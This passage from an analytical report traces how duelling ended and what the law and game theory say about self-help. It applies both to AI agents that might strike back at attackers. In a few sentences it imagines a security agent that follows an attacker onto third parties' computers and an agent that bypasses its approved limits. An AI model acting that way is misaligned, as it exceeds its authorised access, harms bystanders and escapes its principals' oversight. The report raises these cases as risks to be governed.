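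English law treated killing in a duel as murder, but judges and juries were unwilling to see gentlemen hang for it. A survivor who had followed the rules of honour could expect a pardon or a conviction for manslaughter with a token punishment. For an army officer, breaking the law was usually safer than refusing a challenge, because his colleagues did punish refusal. They "sent him to Coventry", which meant that they would not speak to him except on duty.

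American legislators kept passing laws against duelling although nobody enforced the existing ones. Wells (2001), in *The End of the Affair?*, recounts that after a duel killed Congressman Jonathan Cilley in 1838, a senator proposed up to five years in prison for sending a challenge in Washington, where duelling was already illegal. Kentucky made its officials swear that they had never fought a duel, and still did in 2023. The oath had some promise because it let a man with political ambitions refuse a challenge without seeming afraid. But according to Shaw (2024), in *Dueling*, Wells concluded that Southern bans had little effect.

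A model by Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, helps to explain why. People choose how far to go in some harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, and then meet a partner at random. Each has a preferred level, but also loses something if his behaviour differs from his partner's. The law sets a maximum. The authorities detect a breach with probability *q*, and if they miss it, the partner may report it. Only a partner who obeys the law can do so, because a report would draw attention to his own conduct too. The chance of a fine is therefore:

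*q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*

where *s* is the share of people who obey. Suppose the authorities detect 5% of breaches. If 80% of people obey the law, a lawbreaker has an 81% chance of a fine. If a stricter law turns most people into lawbreakers and only 10% still obey, the chance drops to 14.5%, even though the authorities are working as hard as before. The lower risk tempts more people to break the law, which leaves still fewer to report them.

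Duellists were especially hard to catch because they did not meet at random. Both men and both seconds were breaking the law, so *s* was close to zero among those who knew most about the fight. Acemoglu and Jackson give duelling as an example of an activity where private reporting has little effect. Heavier fines only partly solve the problem. They reduce the number of lawbreakers, but those who remain are the most committed, and each goes further because he expects to meet others like himself. Acemoglu and Jackson find that tightening a law gradually works better than a sudden ban, because at each step enough people obey the law to report the rest.

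Evidence from London offers some support for the model's account of reporting. Police at Bow Street stopped duels in the late eighteenth century, often after a tip-off, perhaps from the duellists' friends. Bystanders also tried to stop them, as when several bathers in Hyde Park ran from the lake to separate two American duellists but arrived too late to save one of them. However, the model does not prove that a ban must wait for opinion to change. Acemoglu and Jackson cite civil rights law in the American South as a counterexample, because federal enforcement changed customs there that most white people had supported.

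### England gives it up

By 1800 fewer people watched English duels. Duellists had moved from London's squares to heaths and fields, where strangers were less likely to interfere, and some hid their wounds from their families. Critics in newspapers and debating societies attacked the custom. Gentlemen could also answer an insult in court or in the press. A quarrel between a Colonel McCarthy and a Lieutenant Leeson led to a court case, a duel, a brawl, at least two more court cases and a series of letters to *The Times*. The duel only made the quarrel worse, and McCarthy finally announced that he would leave the matter to the public and the courts.

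Officers still had to worry about their colleagues, and the government changed that in the 1840s. In 1843 Lieutenant-Colonel David Fawcett died in a duel with his brother-in-law, and the authorities refused his widow a pension. Prince Albert proposed courts of honour, in which officers would judge such quarrels, but military leaders rejected the idea. In 1844 the army revised its disciplinary code, the Articles of War, to declare it honourable to apologise for an insult and to accept an apology, and to threaten duellists with dismissal. Parliament had also allowed defendants in criminal libel cases, from 1843, to plead that their statements were true and that publishing them served the public.

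Shoemaker lists the pension policy, the Articles of War, the libel law and a change in judges' attitudes as the short-term causes of the end of duelling. They came so close together that nobody can measure their effects separately. But the pension rule gave married officers a respectable excuse to refuse challenges for their wives' sake. Shoemaker agrees with the historian Antony Simpson that many men must have disliked duelling all along, because they took up this excuse so quickly.

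Earlier quarrels make that believable. In 1779 the politician William Adam at first accepted Charles James Fox's assurance that he had meant no insult, then challenged him because Adam's friends were not satisfied. If many men fought mainly because they thought others expected it, a public rule against duelling could remove that expectation and change their behaviour within a few years. Severe punishment seems to have mattered less. After the last fatal duel in England, between two Frenchmen in 1852, three of the seconds went to prison for only two months.

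### Germany, France and the American South

Prussia had the courts of honour that Britain rejected, but they did not end duelling. They were panels of officers who judged whether a colleague had behaved honourably. An officer who refused a challenge could lose his commission. In an order of 1874, King Wilhelm I said that the army would not tolerate an officer who did not know how to defend his honour. The German penal code punished duellists with fortress confinement, a form of custody that carried no disgrace. In 1897 Wilhelm II required officers to bring their quarrels to a council of honour before fighting, but he did not forbid the fight. The courts adjudicated disputes, but they belonged to an army that expected its officers to use self-help.

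In France, politicians and journalists kept duelling through the nineteenth century. From 1837 the highest court held that the ordinary law of homicide applied to duels, but juries usually acquitted. French duels had become fairly safe, with many ending at the first wound, so the public had less reason to demand an end to them. Duelling faded in both countries after the First World War.

In the American South, at least five duels in every decade from 1800 to 1860 involved past, present or future senators, but none did in the 1860s. Ahn and colleagues attribute this sudden end to stronger courts and government after the Civil War. They cite Jensen and Ramey's *Going postal* (2020), which used post offices to measure the reach of the state and found fewer duels where there were more post offices. But the war also killed about 13% of white Confederate males aged 10 to 44 and abolished slavery,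 on which the duelling class had depended, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from stronger courts. Duelling also ended less suddenly than the senators' record suggests, since the two newspapers reported 130 duels during the war years and New Orleans had three in quick succession in 1872.

The North had largely abandoned duelling much earlier, after Vice President Aaron Burr killed Alexander Hamilton in 1804. The duel ruined Burr politically in the North, but Nashville gave him a hero's welcome. Northern newspapers mocked duellists, while Southern ones reported that the duellists had settled matters honourably. In terms of Ahn and colleagues' model, a duel still repaired a man's reputation in the South but no longer did so in the North.

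Ending the duel did not necessarily end the violence. A Southern writer complained in 1878 that street fights were fifty times as deadly as duels. He admired the old code and surely exaggerated, but the danger was real. *Honorable Hotbloods* (Humanities, 2008) describes two Kentucky officers with an old quarrel who met by chance in a hotel lobby in 1900 and started shooting. One of them died, along with four bystanders, who would have been much safer if the officers had fought a formal duel.

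### What best explains the end

Weak courts explain duelling in the American South fairly well, but not in Germany, where officers still duelled under a strong state with capable judges. The credit theory has a similar problem, since London was a centre of banking when its duels peaked, and Germany had large modern banks by the late nineteenth century. The patronage theory does not fit the order of events in either country. Britain introduced open competition for most of its civil service in 1870, after duelling had ended, while Prussia had examined its officials since the eighteenth century and still had duels. Allen and Reed's idea may still hold within the German officer corps, where a willingness to fight remained a condition of membership.

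The comparison best fits the simpler explanation that duelling lasted as long as a man's own circle punished him for refusing. The British army stopped punishing refusal in 1844, while the German army continued. The American North stopped approving of duels after 1804, but the South approved of them until the Civil War. Courts and libel laws probably helped by giving men another way to respond to an insult, but they could not help much while using them looked like cowardice. However, there are only a handful of cases, and opinion may have shifted partly because courts improved.

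The English sequence is more promising than the French one of 1626 for an authority that wants to ban self-help. In England, people already had other remedies they were willing to use, and then the institution that had rewarded fighting made it respectable to refuse. A marketplace for AI agents could apply the same idea by compensating firms that report an attack and do not retaliate, so that they don't lose money or business by holding back. It would also need reports from firms that are not retaliating, because two firms that have hacked each other both have a reason to keep quiet.

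The parallel has limits. A duel needed two willing men, whereas a counterstrike needs only one attacker and can hit a firm that never agreed to any rules. Agents also don't fear looking cowardly unless their principals build in something like that fear. That could make a ban easier to enforce than it was among gentlemen, since one software update can change how all of a firm's agents respond to an attack.

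## Legal rules: which self-help the law still allows

Courts replaced the feud and the duel but did not abolish self-help. People may still fight off an attacker or cut back a neighbour's overhanging branches without asking a judge first. The law limits such acts with conditions, most of them centuries old. English and American judges have applied these conditions to devices that use force while their owners are away. Those cases are the closest precedent for an AI agent that responds to an attack without anyone's approval.

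### Blackstone's list

In the third volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1768), the English jurist William Blackstone described the main remedies that people could carry out themselves. They could defend themselves and their families, take back their goods, and re-enter land that somebody had wrongly occupied. They could remove a nuisance, such as a gate that blocked a public road. Under a remedy called distress, they could seize a debtor's goods until he paid, or impound stray cattle until the owner paid for the trampled crops.

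Urgency and proportion are among the conditions that recur throughout the list. Blackstone explained that people could remove a nuisance themselves because such injuries "cannot wait for the slow progress of the ordinary forms of justice". Someone who used more force than his defence required became an aggressor, and a landlord who seized goods worth far more than the unpaid rent was liable for the excess.

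Self-help also had to be peaceful. If a man found his missing horse at a fair or an inn, he could take it. But he could not break into a private stable or cross a third person's land to get it unless the horse had been stolen. Otherwise, he had to sue. Blackstone feared that if people could use force to recover their property, the strong would make the law for the weak.

Finally, a court could review the act afterwards. A tenant could recover goods his landlord had seized by giving security and promising to contest the seizure in court, where the landlord had to justify it. Modern American law also puts much of the risk of error on the person who acts. It usually excuses someone who hits a man he reasonably but wrongly believed was attacking him, but not someone who takes another person's property honestly believing it is his own. By that reasoning, a firm that disabled the wrong company's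 server would have to pay for the damage even if the mistake was understandable.

### Repossession and eviction

Repossession is probably the most familiar form of self-help in modern commerce. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law, and every American state has adopted its rules on secured loans. Under section 9-609, a lender whose borrower has defaulted may take the collateral, or disable equipment where it stands, without going to court, as long as there is no breach of the peace. Courts decide what counts as a breach, because the Code does not define it. A lender's agent can usually tow a car from the street at night, but he usually has to stop if the owner comes out and objects, and he may not break a lock or threaten anyone. The loan contract cannot loosen these limits, and the borrower can sue for losses from a wrongful repossession.

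Self-help repossession works fairly well because the borrower agreed to it in advance and the facts are usually simple. The lender knows whether he has made his payments and which car it financed. The manufacturer in the invented case has neither advantage when thousands of requests arrive under its supplier's name.

Eviction law has moved away from self-help. Landlords in England and America could once remove a tenant who had lost the right to stay, if they did so peacefully or, in some places, with no more than reasonable force. Most American states now require a court order to evict a residential tenant, and some extend the rule to businesses. In *Berg v. Wiley* (1978), a Minnesota landlord had changed the locks on a restaurant while the tenant was out, with a police officer present. Nobody was hurt, but the state's supreme court thought that only the tenant's absence had prevented a confrontation.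 It also pointed out that landlords no longer needed self-help because they could use a fast court procedure for eviction.

That reasoning depends on how quickly courts can act. Legislators first gave landlords a court procedure that took days instead of months, and judges then took away their right to self-help. If an adjudicator could rule on a flood of messages within minutes, which no court today comes close to doing, the same argument would apply to many forms of self-help by AI agents.

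### Spring guns

A spring gun is a firearm that goes off when somebody touches a wire. English landowners used them against poachers, and for a long time the law tolerated them. In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), judges refused compensation to a trespasser because he knew there were spring guns in the wood.

*Bird v Holbrook* (1828) concerned a man injured by a spring gun he had not been warned about. Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth £20, he set the gun and put up no notice, because he wanted to catch whoever was responsible. One evening in March 1825, while it was still light, a neighbour's peahen flew into the garden. Bird, who was 19, offered to fetch it for a servant. He climbed the wall, called out a few times, and jumped down. He touched the gun's wire, and the shot wounded him badly in the leg.

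The Court of Common Pleas ruled for Bird. Chief Justice Best thought it inhuman to set such a gun without notice. Justice Burrough reasoned that if Holbrook had been in the garden, he would not even have had the right to arrest Bird, and that he could not do indirectly what the law forbade him to do directly. This reasoning could apply to any automatic device. Parliament had meanwhile banned most spring guns in 1827, except those that protected a house at night.

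The victim in *Katko v. Briney* (Iowa Supreme Court, 1971) was much less sympathetic. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had broken into repeatedly for ten years. They had boarded up windows and posted no-trespassing signs. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at an intruder's stomach, then lowered it towards the legs at his wife's suggestion. Nothing outside warned of the gun. A month later Marvin Katko came in to take old bottles and jars, which he considered antiques. When he opened the bedroom door, the shot destroyed much of his lower right leg.

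Katko admitted that he had no right to be there, and he had pleaded guilty to a minor theft and paid a $50 fine. But a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 to punish the Brineys, and the Iowa court upheld both sums. An owner may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone merely to protect property. The Brineys could not lawfully have shot Katko for taking jars if they had been at home, so they could not lawfully set a gun to shoot him while they were away.

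These cases show that automatic force can hit the wrong person and can be excessive even against a wrongdoer. Holbrook's gun could not distinguish a helpful teenager from a thief. An AI agent might do better, because it can examine logs, ask the other side a question or wait for more evidence. But the Brineys' gun hit a thief, and the court still held them liable because the force was excessive. Better identification would not have helped them, and a warning sign probably wouldn't have either.

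The parallel with computers is imperfect because most counterstrikes would damage data or machines, not people. The rule against deadly force would matter only in unusual cases, such as a strike that shut down a hospital's systems. But Burrough's principle applies to devices other than guns, so an owner who has no right to do something in person does not gain that right by leaving the decision to a device.

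### The law for computers

The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), contains two large obstacles to counterstrikes, as a legal essay from Aspen Digital explains. It forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or intentionally damaging one without authorisation. "Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. The Act covers almost any computer used in commerce or communication across state or national borders, including computers abroad.

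The victim's motive does not seem to matter. The Act also has nothing like the old right to enter a neighbour's land and remove a nuisance, so it is stricter about computers than the common law was about land. Some scholars argue that judges should read the traditional rules of self-help into the Act. Aspen Digital mentions such a proposal by Jeremy and Ariel Rabkin, who draw on the limited right of theft victims to recover their property without violence.

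Judges have had little chance to settle the matter. No federal prosecutor has yet brought a case over hacking back, according to *Delegating Hacking Back* (Stener, 2026). A criminal conviction is therefore uncertain, but a firm could also be sued. The Act lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation seek compensation, so an innocent company whose server went down would have an obvious claim.

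Firms have much more freedom on their own systems. Section 104 of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows a private organisation to monitor and operate "defensive measures" on its own systems for security purposes, and on another organisation's systems with written consent. The Act excludes any measure that would make somebody else's system unusable or substantially harm it.

Section 104 may expire. A stopgap keeps the 2015 Act in force only until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend its liability protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If Section 104 expired, blocking a sender would still not violate the CFAA, which does not prohibit measures that stay within a firm's own systems. But firms would lose an explicit permission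 that their lawyers now rely on, particularly for monitoring.

### Where each rung of the ladder falls

The manufacturer can therefore do a good deal without breaking American law, as long as it stays on the defensive rungs.

| Response | Legal position in the United States | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to deal | Generally lawful | Existing contracts, and competition law if several firms agree on a boycott |
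| Block | Lawful on one's own systems | Possible breach of contract if genuine orders get lost |
| Slow or decoy | Lawful on one's own systems | No tool may go on working inside the sender's machine |
| Disable | Generally unlawful without the owner's consent or legal authority | The CFAA contains no exception for emergencies |
| Retaliate | Unlawful | The common law did not allow it either |

The boundary is least clear when a defensive tool operates on the intruder's own computer. A firm can plant a decoy file that raises an alarm when somebody opens it. If the intruder copies the file and it keeps reporting from his computer, the firm may be violating the CFAA, according to *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026). A trap that deletes data on the intruder's computer carries even greater legal risk.

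Such a firm could argue that it never intentionally accessed the other computer, because the thief carried the trap there himself and nobody sent it a command afterwards. Aspen Digital considers this argument possible but thinks such traps are probably illegal without government authority. The spring-gun cases also count against the argument, since the Brineys were held liable even though Katko set off their shotgun himself by opening the door.

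One lawful way to reach the fourth rung is consent. The CFAA forbids access and damage *without authorisation*, so a supplier could agree in its contract that the manufacturer may suspend the supplier's sales agent during a flood of messages. That would be close to repossession and would likewise need limits and later review. The contract term would not cover a stranger who used the supplier's name, because the stranger would not have agreed to it.

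A firm can also ask a judge for permission. Since 2013 Microsoft has used civil lawsuits to obtain orders against criminal networks. That year it worked with the FBI to disrupt about 1,400 botnets, groups of hijacked computers under a single controller. The software behind them had helped criminals steal more than $500 million. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia issued an emergency order that let Microsoft disable the servers directing another botnet, Trickbot. In 2025 a New York court let it seize 338 websites connected to a password-stealing service. Google has since used court orders to take down dozens of internet domains belonging to IPIDEA, a network that routes traffic through household devices.

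Microsoft brought the cases of 2013 and 2020 against unnamed defendants, which shows that a court can authorise action against a machine before anyone knows who controls it. This partly answers the complaint that adjudication is useless against anonymous attackers. But these were large operations that followed long investigations, by companies with lawyers and analysts available for the work. Raghavan and colleagues, who are lawyers at a firm that advises on such matters, say the method is becoming available to more organisations. A manufacturer losing $50 a minute would still have to block the messages before going to court.

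An AI agent can cross the legal boundary without anyone intending it. Raghavan and colleagues imagine an attacker who takes over a switch inside a company's network. The company's security agent treats the switch as one more system to examine and applies measures that the company has approved. If the agent then follows the attacker onto a third party's computers, the company could face criminal and civil liability for unauthorised access. Raghavan and colleagues warn that the network operator, the software developer and the organisation using the agent could all be liable. A principal would therefore need to specify which machines its agent may touch, rather than give it a general instruction to stop attacks.

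Most other countries also have computer-crime laws that apply to unauthorised access to machines on their territory, wherever the intruder is, according to the law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’*. An agent tracing a connection rarely has reason to notice national borders, so a single response could break the laws of several countries.

### The bill that Congress did not pass

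Some members of Congress tried to loosen the American ban with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. The bill would have given victims who first notified the FBI a defence against prosecution for entering an attacker's computer to identify him, watch his behaviour or interrupt a continuing attack. The defence would not have covered destroying other people's data or endangering public safety, and innocent parties could still have sued.

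These limits look much like Blackstone's. The bill allowed self-help only against a continuing harm, restricted the force and kept a role for courts afterwards, but it never got past committee in either session. According to Stener, the bill failed because of concerns about attribution, foreign policy and immunity. A private firm that broke into a computer abroad might provoke a foreign government, and notifying the FBI would do little to prevent that.

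### The memorandum of August 2026

On 12 August 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a programme that lets selected companies carry out cyber operations for the government. The White House order, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), covers both secret surveillance and operations that disrupt or destroy systems. It applies only to foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans or American interests. It excludes groups that belong to a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction, but officials must assume a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

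The memorandum does not cover ordinary disputes between firms. If a domestic supplier's faulty agent floods the manufacturer, nobody in the programme may strike the supplier's servers. If a foreign criminal gang is responsible, the manufacturer still cannot strike back on its own authority, but it could pass its evidence to a participating company, which could then propose an operation.

Participating companies must be vetted and sign a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security. Each department appoints a director for the programme. The directors must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law.

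The two departments may also require a company to put up at least $1 million, which it would forfeit if it broke its contract. If an operation exceeds its approved limits, for instance by accidentally hitting an American's computer, the company must stop, limit the effects and immediately report what happened. The government must evaluate each company at least once a year.

The word "hack-back" is therefore misleading. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, compare the programme to defence contracting. Private parties carry out a public decision, as they did in medieval Iceland. But an accused Icelander could answer the charge at the assembly, while a target under the programme gets no hearing, and officials are the only check on a company's accusation before the attack.

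### Who pays for a mistake

The programme relies on an exemption in section 1030(f) of the CFAA for lawfully authorised activity of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. According to Cooper and Chertoff, no court has squarely decided whether this protects a private company working for such an agency. Stener argues that the exemption does protect the company when law enforcement delegates the work, and cites two recent federal district court rulings. Until a higher court agrees, a company could be sued and have to litigate the question.

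Even a favourable ruling would leave other risks. The memorandum does not settle how state hacking laws apply or whether the government will cover a company's losses, and it cannot prevent a prosecution abroad. Cooper and Chertoff also point to a recent Supreme Court decision under which contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct it did not order or authorise. They think this matters especially for companies that use AI agents, because an agent that bypasses its limits is no longer acting under government supervision. In *License to Hack*, the law firm Crowell expects AI agents to make breaches of the approved limits more likely, and forfeited bonds and civil claims to follow "at machine speed".

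It is also unclear who would be responsible if a company followed an approved plan and the intelligence was wrong. The Department of Homeland Security did not answer when reporters asked, according to Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (2026). Criminals often work through servers hijacked from third parties, so the machine in an approved plan could belong to another victim. A bond does not solve this problem, because the company forfeits it for breaking its contract, and the company could harm a bystander while keeping to the contract.

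In September 2026, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the programme, arguing that businesses could help the government deter cybercrime (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). Operating procedures were due by 11 October. On 15 October the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not resolved how companies would be paid or protected, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives at large companies will accept such poorly defined risks, so those companies may stay away. The first official status report is due in February 2027.

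### Should private counterstrikes be legal?

The legal scholars Jay Kesan and Carol Hayes made a careful case for some counterstrikes in *Mitigative Counterstriking* (2012). They distinguished strikes that punish an attacker from strikes that only reduce harm and use no more force than protecting the victim requires. On the ladder, they would separate disabling from retaliating and consider allowing the first. The argument is attractive because it extends the existing rule that a person may grab an attacker's arm without waiting for a trial. It is not obvious why a firm should have to wait while an attack damages its systems.

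Another argument for private action is that police cannot respond to most cybercrime, while large technology companies have the infrastructure and intelligence to act against it. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, supports private operations because of their scale and speed and because they might deter attackers. It suggests starting with a limited pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency, and recommends that Congress give participants temporary legal protection.

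But if officials check each target carefully, victims may lose much of the advantage of acting quickly themselves. CSIS acknowledges that it could take months of intelligence work to establish whether a group is criminal or works for a state, by which time the chance to act may have passed. Without careful checks, though, more private counterstrikes will hit the wrong people.

Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer crime, explained in *Virtual Crime, Virtual Deterrence* (2005) why such errors would be hard to avoid. Attackers can easily disguise where an attack comes from, so a right to strike back would lead victims to hit innocent computers. Someone who wanted to harm the supplier could also attack the manufacturer in the supplier's name and let the manufacturer do the damage. This objection applies to disabling as well as retaliation, because even a purely defensive strike can hit the wrong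 target.

In *Is "Hackback" Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* (Schneier 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that a counterattack in peacetime is unjust because it is revenge and punishes people before anyone has found them guilty. He compares private cyber operations to letters of marque, government licences for private ships to attack enemy vessels, and notes that states no longer issue them.

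Schneier's argument is convincing about retaliation but less so about stopping an attack in progress, since self-defence has never required a verdict first. Kerr's argument is harder for Kesan and Hayes to answer. Ordinary self-defence is relatively safe for bystanders because the victim can usually see who is attacking. A firm attacked through a chain of other people's computers cannot, and the machine it can see may belong to a hospital or a university. Making the firm pay for its mistakes would discourage recklessness but would not keep the hospital's systems running.

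The firm also risks retaliation. When American authorities moved against Flax Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, the attackers flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic and stopped only after they realised whom they were attacking. Raghavan and colleagues note that a private company would not have the same protection.

The case for counterstrikes is also much weaker in a dispute between two known firms, because supporters of counterstrikes have in mind criminals whom no court can reach. A supplier has an address and assets, probably has a contract with the manufacturer, and may be able to switch off a faulty agent after one phone call. If the supplier refuses, the manufacturer can block the agent's messages and sue for the loss.

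## Theory: when retaliation deters and when it escalates

A right to strike back could prevent attacks by making attackers fear the response, or it could lead to more attacks as each response provokes another. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can identify when to expect each outcome. Experiments are needed to test whether people and AI agents behave as the theory assumes.

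### The deterrence condition

An agent that weighs costs against benefits will refrain from an attack if:

chance of being correctly punished × penalty > gain

Suppose a firm would gain $1,000 by having its agent flood a rival's agent with requests. Under adjudication, the firm is punished only if the rival brings a claim, the adjudicator holds the right firm liable, and someone collects the penalty. If victims bring claims half the time, adjudicators decide 90% of those claims correctly, and enforcement succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of punishment is 36%. The penalty must then exceed about $2,800 to deter the attack.

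Under self-help, the chance that an attacker is punished depends on whether the victim notices the attack, identifies the source, and is able and willing to strike back. Both the chance and the severity of punishment therefore depend on the victim's strength.

Punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence, because an agent compares what happens if it attacks with what happens if it doesn't. If the firm faced a 16% chance of retaliation even when it had done nothing, attacking would raise its risk by only 20 percentage points, from 16% to 36%, and the penalty would have to exceed $5,000 to deter it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this difference to measure how strongly a threat deters.

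### Tit-for-tat with errors

Firms that trade regularly can punish each other in later dealings. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting. Over many rounds, a player may cooperate because he expects the other to punish a defection. For the manufacturer and its supplier, cooperating could mean keeping to an agreed number of messages, and defecting could mean sending far more.

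The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, the second against 62 other programs. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recovered the original code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. The mix of programs suited it unusually well, since they cooperated in 75% of their moves on average.

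Axelrod's players always made the move they intended. Real agents make mistakes, and a single mistake can trap two tit-for-tat players in a cycle of retaliation. If the supplier's agent defects by mistake, the manufacturer's agent defects in the next round, while the supplier's agent cooperates because the manufacturer's agent cooperated in the last one. They then swap moves every round, each punishing the other for the last punishment, until another mistake occurs. That mistake is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation.

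Over a long series, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four possible combinations of moves. Each player therefore cooperates only half the time and averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points a round instead of 3, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, derive this average for any small error rate.

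A lower error rate delays the first mistake but does not change the long-run average. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, at least one errs in about 2% of rounds (1 − 0.99²), so the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. That is nearly a year for two firms that deal with each other once a week, but about five seconds for two agents that exchange ten messages a second.

### What forgiveness costs

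An agent can break the cycle by sometimes ignoring a defection. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that some unconditional generosity repairs tit-for-tat without exposing a player to exploitation. If two players each forgive a share *g* of defections at random and err at a rate *e*, the share of rounds in which each cooperates is:

*q* / (*q* + *e*), where *q* = *g*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *g*)*e*

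Here *q* is the chance that a player cooperates just after the other defects. The table applies the formula to an error rate of 1%. The last column gives the average score, without errors, of an opponent who defects in every round.

| Share of defections forgiven | Rounds in which each player cooperates | Points a constant defector earns per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 92% | 1.4 |
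| 25% | 96% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 98% | 3.0 |

Forgiving one defection in ten removes most of the damage. Forgiving half removes little more and lets a constant defector earn as much as an honest partner. An opponent that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. It gains 2 points from a single defection and loses 3 in the next round if the other player retaliates, so it comes out ahead on average once the chance of forgiveness exceeds one third. The forgiveness also has to be unpredictable, because if an agent ignored every fourth flood, its opponent could learn which floods would go unpunished.

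Another repair is win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats its last move if it earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. After a mistake, both players defect once and then return to cooperation. However, a constant defector can exploit this strategy in every second round. When Imhof and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, win-stay, lose-shift took over if the benefit of receiving cooperation was more than twice the cost of giving it. Below that threshold, constant defectors took over. Tit-for-tat never prevailed, but its presence helped win-stay, lose-shift do so.

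Imhof and colleagues note that the strategy does not correct errors when players take turns, as agents exchanging messages often do. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that a forgiving strategy did well in that setting unless cooperation brought too little benefit or exploiters already dominated the population.

A player can also show contrition by not retaliating when it is punished for its own mistake. According to *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to errors, and contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have adapted. But contrition requires an agent to recognise its own fault. A supplier's agent that keeps resending a message because of a bug has probably not detected that it is flooding anyone.

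Forgiveness is good for the pair, but it may not give a player the highest score in a mixed population. When Knight and colleagues added 1% errors to Axelrod's tournament, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat lost its lead. The new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, less than both the average and tit-for-tat. This test was somewhat unfair because the people who wrote the programs had not been told to expect errors. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), a larger study of 195 strategies, found none that did well everywhere. Generosity helped when there were errors, while quick retaliation helped in short matches. An agent that meets a stranger once therefore has less reason to forgive than one that deals with a regular supplier.

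The prisoner's dilemma can show how retaliation persists but not how it grows, because every defection does the same amount of harm. Retaliation grows when each response does more harm than the act it answers. Suppose each side means to get even but overestimates the harm it suffered by 10%. After 25 responses, the harm per strike is nearly 11 times the original. If each side instead aims to return 80% of the harm it perceives, the same overestimate makes each response about 88% of the last one, and the exchange dies out. Miller's paradox of the Icelandic feud, in which nobody could get even without outdoing the other side, is an example of escalation. An agent that aims slightly below parity can avoid this escalation, provided the other side does not overestimate by much more.

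### When the victim may blame the wrong agent

Players in the repeated game know who defected, but the victim of a network attack may not know who attacked it. In 1998 the US Defense Department discovered intrusions that came through Abu Dhabi and at first blamed Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Baliga and colleagues, who recount the case, distinguish such misidentification from false alarms, in which the victim perceives an attack that never happened, and from detection failures, in which it misses a real one.

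The model has one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of whom has an opportunity to attack at a time. The defender sees imperfect evidence and decides whether to retaliate and against whom. She gains from hitting the guilty party and loses from hitting an innocent one, so she retaliates only if she is confident enough about who is guilty.

When a defender cannot be sure who attacked it, one attacker's behavior affects the others, even if they have nothing to do with each other. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and suspects the others less. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they attack more often too. In a marketplace for AI agents, one notoriously aggressive agent could make it safer for all the others to attack.

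A defender who detects more attacks is not always safer. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. In any period, Israel has an opportunity to attack, Saudi Arabia has one, or neither does, each with a chance of one third. Iran improves its detection so that it no longer misses Israeli attacks, but the attacks it would have missed before now appear to come from Saudi Arabia.

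| Attack | Iran misses it | It looks Israeli | It looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. Before the improvement, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is 76% likely to be Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates after both. The threat of retaliation deters each country when its gain from attacking is small.

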